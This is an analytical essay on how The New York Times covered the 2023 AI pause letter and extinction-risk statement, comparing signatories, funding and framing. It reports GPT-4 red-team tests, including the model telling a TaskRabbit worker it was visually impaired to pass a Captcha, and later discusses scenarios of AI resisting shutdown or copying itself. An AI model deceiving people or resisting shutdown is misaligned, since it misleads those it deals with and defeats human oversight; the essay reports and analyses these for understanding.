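# New York Times coverage of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction-risk statement

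## The two statements and who signed them

In the spring of 2023, two American nonprofits published warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) signed by prominent scientists and executives. In March the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It became known as the pause letter. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety released a single sentence that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center called this its extinction statement.

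Cade Metz and Gregory Schmidt reported on the pause letter for The New York Times on March 29. Metz covers AI for the paper and wrote *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of the researchers behind modern neural networks. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper and co-host of its podcast *Hard Fork*, covered the extinction statement the day it came out, in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

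### GPT-4 and the pause letter

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions, draft essays and write computer code. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on March 14, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. That May, Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press described the pause letter as a response to GPT-4's release.

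In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute mainly called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. To support its claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks," the institute cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers about early experiments with the model. The institute was at least as worried about the pace of competition as about GPT-4 itself. It described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point developers might need independent review before training new systems, and replied, "That point is now."

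The Future of Life Institute asked for a fairly narrow pause. It would have covered only training runs, the long and expensive computations in which models learn, for systems more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4 and every other existing product could have stayed on the market. The letter contains no measure of "more powerful," which is a real gap in a document that asks for verification. On March 31, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed using the amount of computation that goes into a training run, with a ceiling that no laboratory would exceed during the pause.

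The letter also asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include "all key actors." The institute explained why in the FAQ. The laboratories themselves would probably like a pause, it wrote, but felt pressure from competitors to keep going. A company that stopped alone would lose ground, but none would if they all stopped and could check on one another. If such an agreement could not be reached quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

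The six months were for work. Laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them, so that systems built under the protocols would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." Alongside this the institute asked developers to work with policymakers on a long list of measures:

- new regulators dedicated to AI, and tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
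- watermarks and similar tools to tell synthetic material from real;
- auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for research on AI safety, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

The institute conceded in the FAQ that all this would take longer than six months, but it hoped the pause would help build the political will for it.

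The letter presents the dangers as four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them? Should they risk losing control of civilization? The institute added that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions.

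The list mixes two kinds of danger that later arguments over the letter separated. Propaganda is a present harm, the kind of damage that AI systems already do, along with biased decisions, false information and fraud. Loss of control of civilization is an existential risk, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The letter mentions propaganda and unemployment before superhuman machines. Its text never uses the word "extinction" or mentions bias, but its notes cite works with "existential risk" in their titles and research on bias. That research includes *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models. In the FAQ, the institute also named discrimination and bias as harms that "merit work to solve."

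### One sentence in May

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The extinction-risk statement contains no probability, date or policy, and no account of how AI might kill everyone. Signers agreed only that the risk exists and deserves a high rank among the world's problems. They did not have to endorse the pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested two months earlier.

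The one-sentence statement followed a preamble more than twice as long, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out. In it the Center wrote that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" among experts of how many shared the concern. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who was at the University of Cambridge when the statement came out, described the same difficulty in testimony to Canadian legislators, printed in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026). He said that extinction from AI had been a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared losing their careers over it.

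Krueger had suggested using a single sentence instead of a longer letter, and told the committee that he "initiated" the statement. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, told O'Brien that experts who worried about advanced AI disagreed about which risks were most likely and what to do, but that a short text could unite them. He told Roose that the Center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," because that "dilutes the message."

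Hendrycks was avoiding the pause letter's problem that each added demand gives possible signatories another thing to object to. According to O'Brien, the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the letter's call for a voluntary pause. Some people who did sign it hedged in public, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent." The May statement left out policies that some of its own signatories wanted to promote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favored an international regulator modeled on the United Nations' nuclear agency.

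The statement is only 22 words long, so a signature does not show which danger the signer had in mind. Krueger told O'Brien that he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk" and saw many ways for things to go badly. Hendrycks stressed that the concern was with systems that did not exist yet, and that nobody was blaming GPT-4 or ChatGPT for a danger of extinction. By contrast, the release of a particular product prompted the letter.

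### Who signed which

The clearest difference between the two lists lies in who ran the leading laboratories. Eight of the best-known names divide as follows.

| Name | Position in spring 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of Tesla, SpaceX and (until June) Twitter | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
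| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto; at Google until May | No | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Yes | Yes |
| Andrew Barto | Emeritus professor, University of Massachusetts | Yes | Yes |

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Barto co-wrote the standard one on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. The Future of Life Institute consulted Bengio, Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits while its staff wrote the letter. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

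Some people in the industry wanted a pause. The institute's selection of the letter's most prominent signatories includes three research scientists at DeepMind: Victoria Krakovna (who had also co-founded the institute), Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. It also includes Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, a company known for its image generator. All four also signed the extinction statement. The heads of the three companies that a pause would have affected most did not sign the letter.

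Those three signed the statement, along with other executives, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader of Meta signed. Musk's name is also absent, although two co-founders of xAI, the AI company he started later in 2023, appear on a 2024 version of the Center's list.

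Both lists include people from outside technology. The economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Rachel Bronson, president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, signed the letter. The climate writer Bill McKibben, the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, signed the statement. Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, all of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, signed the Center's statement too.

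The pause letter drew far more signatures than the extinction statement, though its total depends on the date of the count. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on March 29, the day the news broke. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 on May 5 and has since raised its total to 31,810. Roose reported on May 30 that the extinction statement had more than 350 signatures at its release, as did Sara Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same day.

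The organizers collected names in different ways, so these numbers do not measure how popular each position was. The institute invited the public to sign through a form on its website. The Center first approached a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and the text then reached the laboratories, where some employees signed. The Center sorted the names it published into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures," so members of the public had no obvious place on the list.

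The Center also checked identities, by email or through personal contact, before the release. Someone shared the institute's letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had never signed. By March 31 the institute was vouching only for the names at the top of the list.

### The organizations and their money

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Aguirre, another physicist, is its executive director. It campaigns on technologies that could do very large-scale damage, including nuclear and autonomous weapons. Musk, the most famous signatory of the institute's letter, gave the organization $10 million for research grants in 2015. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a much larger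 gift in 2021.

The Center for AI Safety is younger and works only on AI. It is based in San Francisco and describes its mission as reducing "societal-scale risk from AI" through research, advocacy and support for others entering the field. Its main known backer at the time was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records another of $4,025,729 in April 2023, the month before the statement came out. The two grants total about $9.2 million. A last grant of $1,866,559 followed in October 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) called it an "exit grant" meant to cover roughly a year of operations.

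Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy gave away. Moskovitz signed the extinction statement as chief executive of the software company Asana, and Holden Karnofsky signed it as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy.

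## The March 2023 report on the pause letter

The first version of Metz and Schmidt's *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.* (The New York Times, 2023) had eight paragraphs and quoted only the pause letter. About an hour later, the article had 22 paragraphs and included an interview. News Sniffer, a website that saves successive versions of news stories, recorded seven changes in all. Archived versions 1, 2, 5 and 6 show what the reporters put first and what they added later.

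### From a summary to a full report

In the first version of the article, Metz and Schmidt mostly quoted the letter. They included its warning of an "out-of-control race" among laboratories, its plan for "shared safety protocols" and its fallback of a government moratorium. They closed with its hopeful passage about an "A.I. summer," in which people enjoy the benefits of the systems they already have. They added two short paragraphs of their own on chatbots, mentioning that critics fault the tools for getting details wrong and spreading misinformation.

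The Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months, but none of the four versions gives that figure or any other length. Someone who read only the Times could have thought the proposal was for an open-ended halt, which would ask much more of a company. The versions also leave out the letter's four questions about the dangers of AI, so readers learned that the signatories saw "profound risks to society and humanity" but not which risks the letter listed.

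Version 2 filled part of the gap with reporting. Metz and Schmidt explained how large language models work and described "hallucination," the researchers' word for a model making things up. They pointed out that people often can't tell true output from false because the systems present both with the same apparent confidence.

Metz and Schmidt also described tests that outside researchers ran on GPT-4 before its release, at OpenAI's request. The researchers got the system to suggest how to buy illegal firearms online, describe how to make dangerous substances from household items, and write Facebook posts meant to convince women that abortion is unsafe. In another test, GPT-4 used TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get past a Captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the human worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a visually impaired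 person. OpenAI then made changes, and the reporters wrote that GPT-4 "no longer does these things."

These tests are the best evidence of danger in the article. The letter doesn't mention them, though the Future of Life Institute cited the TaskRabbit episode in its FAQ two days later. Most of the tests concern people misusing a model. In the TaskRabbit case, the system itself deceived someone, which is closer to what people fear when they worry about losing control of AI. Metz and Schmidt did not make that connection. They reported that some people think AI could destroy humanity, but did not explain why.

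By version 5, The New York Times had added four paragraphs, three of them on whether a halt could happen. Metz and Schmidt called swift government action "a slim possibility," because lawmakers had done little to regulate AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had recently told the paper that American politicians didn't understand the technology well. In Europe, a law proposed in 2021 would make companies assess how their AI systems might affect health, safety and individual rights. Version 6, about three hours later, added a missing period.

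The fourth new paragraph was a single sentence saying that Sam Altman did not sign the letter. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported for TIME that Altman's name had briefly appeared among the signatories and then vanished. Kelly (2023), in *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause*, at first reported for CNN that both Altman and Bill Gates had signed, and CNN had to publish a correction after the institute removed their names. The Times correctly reported in version 5 that Altman had not signed, but it did not tell readers that the list contained fake signatures.

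### The people in the article

The Times's headline and opening sentence name only Musk. The third paragraph adds Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple; Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for president in 2020; and Rachel Bronson, whose *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* "sets the Doomsday Clock." From version 2 on, the article also names Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur who, Metz and Schmidt wrote, "has long complained of flaws in A.I. systems." None of these people is known for building the technology the letter is about.

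The institute's own list of signatories began with two AI researchers. A reprint of the letter in the trade publication EMSNow, *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, lists Yoshua Bengio first and Stuart Russell second. None of the four archived versions of the Times article names either of them. I think the Times chose the wrong names for a reader who wants to know how seriously to take the letter. Bengio is a Turing Award winner, and his asking his own field to stop is stronger evidence of expert worry than a former presidential candidate asking it to. Metz, who had written a history of the field, almost certainly recognized Bengio's name. Caution about fake signatures might explain the omission, but other reporters named both men that week.

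Nearly every outlet led with Musk. Fortune's headline named him first (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*), as did those of TIME, CNN and Reuters. The articles themselves differed more. *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, by Narayan, Hu and colleagues at Reuters, was the most wide-ranging.

| Report | Names Bengio or Russell | Gives the length of the pause | Quotes an opponent | Mentions Musk's funding of the institute |
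| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The New York Times, versions 1, 2, 5 and 6 | No | No | No | No |
| Reuters (Narayan and colleagues) | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CNN (Kelly) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| TIME (Perrigo) | No | Yes | No | No |

Marcus, the Times's main interviewee, had signed the letter. He said a moratorium would be hard to bring about, but the archived versions quote nobody who opposed the letter or thought a moratorium was a bad idea. Other outlets quoted critics. Narayan and colleagues quoted Marcus too, but also Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, who saw no need "to pull the handbrake" and wanted stricter transparency rules instead. *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), from the Boston public broadcaster GBH, quoted James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell. He liked the idea of a pause but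 called the letter vague, and called Musk "deeply hypocritical" given Tesla's resistance to accountability for its self-driving cars.

The omission of Musk's funding of the institute is a smaller fault, partly because other outlets had trouble describing it correctly. Kelly called the institute "a nonprofit backed by Musk." Narayan and colleagues, citing the European Union's transparency register, wrote that the Musk Foundation and two other organizations were its primary funders. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published two days after the letter came out, had to be corrected to say that the foundation was a major donor, not the primary one. In the same story, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Metz and Schmidt mentioned that Musk had co-founded OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from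 a ceiling set at GPT-4, and they should have told readers about his funding as well.

### Extinction and nearer dangers

Metz and Schmidt divided the signatories into two groups. Some were "known for repeatedly expressing concerns that A.I. could destroy humanity." Others, including Marcus, worried more about near-term dangers, such as disinformation and people relying on chatbots for medical and emotional advice. This distinction usefully corrects the idea that everyone who signed expected the end of the world. The Times had it in the article within about an hour, but in version 5 it is in the 24th of 26 paragraphs.

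A few lines earlier, the reporters wrote that many researchers, academics and executives had worried for years about greater harm from AI, and that some belonged to "a vast online community called rationalists or effective altruists." These are two separate groups, though many people belong to both. Rationalists gathered around blogs and forums, especially the website LessWrong, to practice reasoning more accurately, and have long discussed the dangers of superhuman AI. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some of them work on existential risk, while others give to malaria prevention or campaign for farm animals. Neither group is defined by the belief that AI could destroy humanity.

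The passage also makes that belief seem more confined to a subculture than it was. Russell had laid out the problem of controlling advanced AI in *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book that the letter cites. Naming the online community but not Russell made the more extreme worry easier to dismiss.

Marcus does not fit neatly on one side of the division either. He told Perrigo that there were "serious near-term and far-term risks." The day after his Times interview, he wrote in *The Open Letter Controversy* that many signatories were worried "at least as much" about short-term risk as about long-term risk. He didn't think that large language models were close to human-level general intelligence, but he argued that unreliable systems could still do great damage when companies deployed them widely and nobody regulated them.

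The Times quoted Marcus calling the letter "not perfect" but reported little else about his reservations. On the day the letter was released, he asked in *A temporary pause on training* how anyone would tell what was more powerful than GPT-4 when OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's design. Later, in *I am not afraid of robots*, he called the letter "too hypey" about general intelligence and admitted that he had signed despite that objection. He would have preferred his own proposal, written a month earlier with the Canadian member of parliament Michelle Rempel Garner, to halt wide deployment but let research continue. He signed because about 30 significant people already had, and he thought a coalition mattered more than his own wording. He saw no realistic chance of a moratorium.

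Marcus, the Times's chief interviewee, wrote that the "real news" was that people who were not natural allies had come together, not that Musk had signed. His example was himself and Bengio, who had argued heatedly in a 2019 debate. Marcus was answering the letter's critics rather than the Times, but the archived versions of the Times report do not mention Bengio by name.

### What early signatories said they wanted

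One interview can't establish what a thousand people meant by signing the letter. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), questioned more signatories. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through written forms.

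Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but saw that its famous signatories would get attention. Others wanted to prod regulators. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast.

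The paper is ambiguous about how many respondents envisioned the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Struckman and Kupiec wrote "Nor did a large majority", which probably means that most did not, but could mean only that fewer than a large majority did. They stated more clearly elsewhere that a few respondents shared the letter's existential focus and many were far more preoccupied with present problems. Respondents' worries included fraud, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots, badly paid data workers and the power of a few companies.

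So the study supports Metz and Schmidt's division, and suggests that the group they put second was larger, at least among respondents. But the division does not fit every respondent. Andrew Barto told the students he feared that propagandists would use AI to manipulate politics. He also feared that a system might pursue exactly the objective its designers wrote down and produce something they never wanted, which is a standard argument for existential risk. He signed the extinction statement in May.

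Struckman and Kupiec's paper is good evidence that people signed for very different reasons, but a poor basis for estimating how many held each view. They wrote it for an MIT course, deliberately oversampled MIT, and acknowledged an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias." About three-quarters of the people they wrote to contributed nothing, and those who did may have been the ones most eager to explain their doubts.

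Its figure for the letter's total support is also doubtful. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter drew more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, and Marcus used the same number, but the institute's totals, then and since, are far lower. The larger figure may include submissions that the institute had not checked or later rejected.

### The executives answer

The Times's podcast *Hard Fork* raised the letter with one of the companies it was aimed at. On March 30, Casey Newton, who hosts the podcast with Roose, quoted the opening paragraphs of Metz and Schmidt's article in his own newsletter, Platformer. *The AI industry really should slow down a little* also included details missing from the archived versions of their article, such as the fake signatures, Musk's funding and a critic's description of the letter as a "hot mess." Newton still supported a pause, calling it "a minor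 request in the grand scheme of things."

The next day Newton and Roose released an interview with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Pichai liked the spirit of the letter but said it was "not fully clear to me how you would do something like that today." Roose suggested Pichai could email his engineers and tell them to take six months off. He answered that this would achieve little if other companies carried on, and that no pause could work "without getting governments involved."

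Pichai's objection is weaker than it sounds, since the letter called for a joint pause and for governments to impose one if that failed. He and the institute both cited the precedent of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA after halting some of them. They differed on whether Google should commit itself to anything in the meantime. Asked whether AI could destroy humanity, Pichai put that within "a spectrum of possibilities," a notable concession from the head of a company building AI.

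Altman responded on April 13 at an event at MIT. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he said that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and disclosed that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. If so, a pause would have had little immediate effect on OpenAI, though it would have bound the company for the following months. Altman also agreed with "parts of the thrust" of the letter. Business Today's *Sam Altman reacts to Elon Musk and other tech experts' letter* (2023) reports that he pointed out that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months after training it and before releasing it.

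Later in April the Times looked more closely at Musk's own interests. Fox Business' *Elon Musk ramps up AI efforts as he warns of pitfalls* summarized the Times's reporting that OpenAI had been paying Twitter about $2 million a year for data, and that Musk thought this was too little and cut off the supply. By then he was building up his own AI work. In June he told a technology conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*).

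## Kevin Roose's May 2023 report and the paper's later coverage

In March the Times built its report on the pause letter around Musk. The best-known signatories of the May statement included the heads of AI laboratories, and Roose opened with them, reporting that "a group of industry leaders" had warned that the technology they were building might one day threaten humanity's existence. He quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and then named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, with their titles.

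Roose next named Hinton and Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of modern AI. He added in parentheses that the third, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and shared their Turing Award, had not signed, but he didn't give LeCun's reasons. Readers still learned far more from these names than from those in the March article, which left Bengio out. By the end of the fourth paragraph, they knew that the heads of three leading laboratories and two of the field's most honored scientists shared a worry, and that a third scientist of equal standing had not signed.

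Roose described the signatories as "more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I." That is too narrow, because the Center for AI Safety's press release also mentions philosophers, legal scholars, and scientists who study pandemics and the climate. Most of them had no AI product to sell, which matters to readers wondering whether the warning was self-interested.

### Whom Roose quoted

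Roose quoted only Hendrycks and Altman. Altman's words came from Senate testimony earlier that month, so Hendrycks was the only person quoted about the statement itself. He called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers." The list of 350 names is good evidence that more than a handful of people were worried, but it can't show how common the worry was among AI researchers, because nobody reported how many people had declined to sign.

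Altman appears in five of the article's 21 paragraphs, which cover his White House meeting, his testimony, his proposal for an international agency and his support for licensing the makers of large models. Readers learned much about what OpenAI wanted from governments but nothing about what Hinton or Bengio wanted.

Roose noted the oddity of executives warning about a technology that many of them were "furiously racing to build," but he gave no executive's reason for carrying on. The Washington Post gave Altman's in a report that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). Altman had told Congress that it was better to release the technology early, while society could still learn to judge its risks, than to wait until it was too powerful to control.

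Roose gave the skeptics one two-sentence paragraph and named none of them. He wrote that they thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity's existence and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. In the next paragraph, which begins "But others," he countered with claims about how quickly AI was improving. He left out the objection that the warning might serve the companies. The Post included it and quoted Tim Wu, a former White House technology adviser, who said AI's harms were real but not yet "like nuclear technology." O'Brien's Associated Press report, which KSL ran as *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, also left its critics unnamed but mentioned their complaint that dire warnings hyped the companies' products.

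Roose probably had time to call a critic, because the Center most likely gave the Times the statement and the list of signatories in advance, on condition that it wait to publish. Slashdot's *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, a post on a technology discussion site, preserves an early text of his article. In it, the leaders are still "planning to warn on Tuesday" and the Center has yet to release its statement, but the number of signatures and the most famous names already appear. Neither the Center nor the Times has confirmed this arrangement, but such embargoes are routine, and the Future of Life Institute had set one for its letter.

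### How it would happen

Roose wrote that AI might cause "societal-scale disruptions within a few years," although "researchers sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen." This is a fair criticism of the statement but less fair to researchers in general, since Roose had recently heard one of them try to explain it.

Four days earlier, he and Newton had released a *Hard Fork* episode, *The Surgeon General's Social Media Warning + A.I.'s Existential Risks* (The New York Times, 2023). In the second part, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra discussed how AI could lead to a "doomsday scenario." Even two sentences from that conversation would have helped readers of the May 30 article judge the warning, since they learned that famous people feared extinction but not what those people thought might cause it.

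Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, the Center's main known backer. Roose described the Center only as "a nonprofit organization" and didn't discuss its funding. Nothing suggests that the money changed his reporting, but readers should have been told that the same grantmaker funded the statement's organizer and employed the previous week's expert.

Roose was right that the pause letter "did not have many signatures from the leading A.I. labs." Its prominent signatories included three DeepMind researchers, while the Post counted 38 members of Google DeepMind among those who signed the May statement.

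### The headlines

The Center headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn." The Times used "Industry Leaders Warn," and the German broadcaster DW wrote of "Top AI executives." Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* was closest to the critics' position, with the word "hype" in its headline and a caption listing present harms such as exploited labor and stolen data.

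| Report | Who warns, in the headline | First people named in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Safety, press release | "Top AI Scientists" | Hinton and Bengio |
| The New York Times (Roose) | "Industry Leaders" | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| Washington Post (The Spokesman-Review) | "tech leaders" | Altman |
| Associated Press (KSL) | "experts" | Altman and Hinton |
| Popular Science | "Big Tech" | Hinton, Altman and Scott |

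"Scientists" suggests that people who understand the technology have found a danger in it, but suggests nothing about their interests. "Industry leaders" suggests that the signers control the technology and make money from it, which makes the warning more startling but also easier to distrust. On Slashdot, one of the first people to reply to Roose's opening paragraphs asked why the companies didn't just stop building the threat. Others suspected a pitch to investors, or an attempt to get rules that would hold back smaller rivals. Slashdot's users aren't typical newspaper readers, but the label "industry leaders" does invite these questions, which few people would ask a professor.

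Both labels are incomplete. Bengio worked at a university, and Hinton had just left Google, he said, to speak more freely, while Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, whom the Center listed as the scientists behind the GPT models and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "Scientists and executives" would have described the list correctly, and O'Brien and the Post both opened their articles with similar wording. The Center has little reason to object to the Times's order of names, because its own list of notable signatories starts with the three chief executives.

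The statement's comparison also changed in several texts. The Center asked that reducing the risk of extinction be a priority *alongside* pandemics and nuclear war, which does not mean the dangers are equal in size. Roose wrote that AI should count as a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars," and the Post's headline has "on par with nukes." The Center made this change first, in a press release that described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War."

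### Metz's explainer

Metz supplied the missing explanation in June, in an article that the Times syndicated and the Oman Observer ran as *How could AI destroy humanity?*. He wrote that the recent warnings had been "notably light on details" and that the AI systems of the time could not destroy humanity.

In his scenario, companies, governments or independent researchers give AI systems more and more autonomy and connect them to power grids, stock markets and weapons. The systems then do something people did not want, and when people try to shut them down, the systems resist or copy themselves. Metz illustrated the unwanted behavior with a well-known thought experiment in which a machine asked for as many paper clips as possible turns everything, including people, into paper clip factories. The machine does harm by following its instructions much too literally, not out of malice, which is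 the fear Barto had described to the MIT students.

The last step is the hardest to believe, and Metz didn't explain why a program would resist being switched off. The standard argument is that a system can't achieve most goals once someone has turned it off, so one that plans well has a reason to prevent that, even without a survival instinct. Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, came closest to this in the article. He argued that systems told to "make some money" might end up breaking into banks, or replicating themselves when someone tried to turn them off.

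Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute described a slower route. People would gradually delegate decisions to AI until the machinery running the economy was no longer under human control and nobody could turn it off, just as nobody could shut down the S&P 500. This scenario doesn't require AI to rebel, which may be why it is more persuasive than the paper-clip scenario.

Metz also checked the scenario against existing technology. AutoGPT, a project that let a language model pursue goals over many steps, tended to get stuck in endless loops. Researchers had given another system everything it needed to replicate itself, but it failed. He repeated the Captcha story from the March article as an example of unexpected behavior. Bengio agreed that current systems were not "anywhere close" to an existential risk, but said there was too much uncertainty about the next one, two or five years.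 This is the most useful quotation in the article because it separates the danger of current products from the danger of what research might later produce, a point on which many critics and defenders of the statement argued past each other.

Unlike Roose, Metz named a skeptic. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, said "hypothetical" was a polite word for his view of talk about existential risk. The article doesn't give his reasons, so readers couldn't weigh them against Bengio's argument.

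Metz was also the first of the two to describe where the organizers came from. He wrote that both nonprofits were "closely tied" to a community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who began warning about AI in the early 2000s. As in March, he treated rationalists and effective altruists as one group, this time a "community of believers." He also reported that many people from this community worked at OpenAI and DeepMind because they thought those who understood the dangers were the best people to build the technology, which helps explain the oddity Roose had noticed. Metz didn't mention that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, paid for much of the Center's work, although this is stronger evidence of a tie than reading the same writers.

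### News reports after 2023

In July 2023 Roose reported from inside Anthropic, whose chief executive was one of the first three signatories he had named in May. In *Leaving The Times*, he counted two *Hard Fork* interviews with Altman, two with Amodei and three with Hassabis in nearly four years. These long interviews let the executives defend themselves to listeners, which the May article had not done. They also made the three men the most familiar voices on a risk that many people outside their companies had studied for longer.

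The paper's later coverage also drew on a different kind of source, AI company insiders. In June 2024 a group of them published a letter accusing AI companies of recklessness, and New York Post (2024) credited the Times with reporting it first. One organizer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that April because he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly." He told the Times that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or severely harming humanity at 70 percent. That figure is his own judgment, not a calculation. But the 2023 statement gave no probability, and most of its corporate signatories kept their jobs, so readers had less evidence of how strongly those signatories believed it.

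Roose later profiled Yudkowsky for the paper in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). The profile opens with Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. Roose called Yudkowsky Silicon Valley's version of "a doomsday preacher." This religious vocabulary goes back at least to Metz's explainer, which used the words "believers" and "Cassandras" of the tech industry, although the Cassandra of myth was right. Words like "prophet" and "preacher" lead readers to treat a claim about machines as a matter of faith, and they fit Yudkowsky's manner better than they fit Bengio, who says he does not know.

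### The opinion pages

The paper's opinion writers and guest essayists have disagreed more openly than its news reporters could. Tyler Austin Harper wrote one of the skeptical essays in 2024. In an interview for Vox's podcast *The Gray Area*, he compared the alarm over AI with earlier panics about human extinction. That history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when the world will end, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, because the earlier fears were about other dangers, and people who survive one danger may still face a new one.

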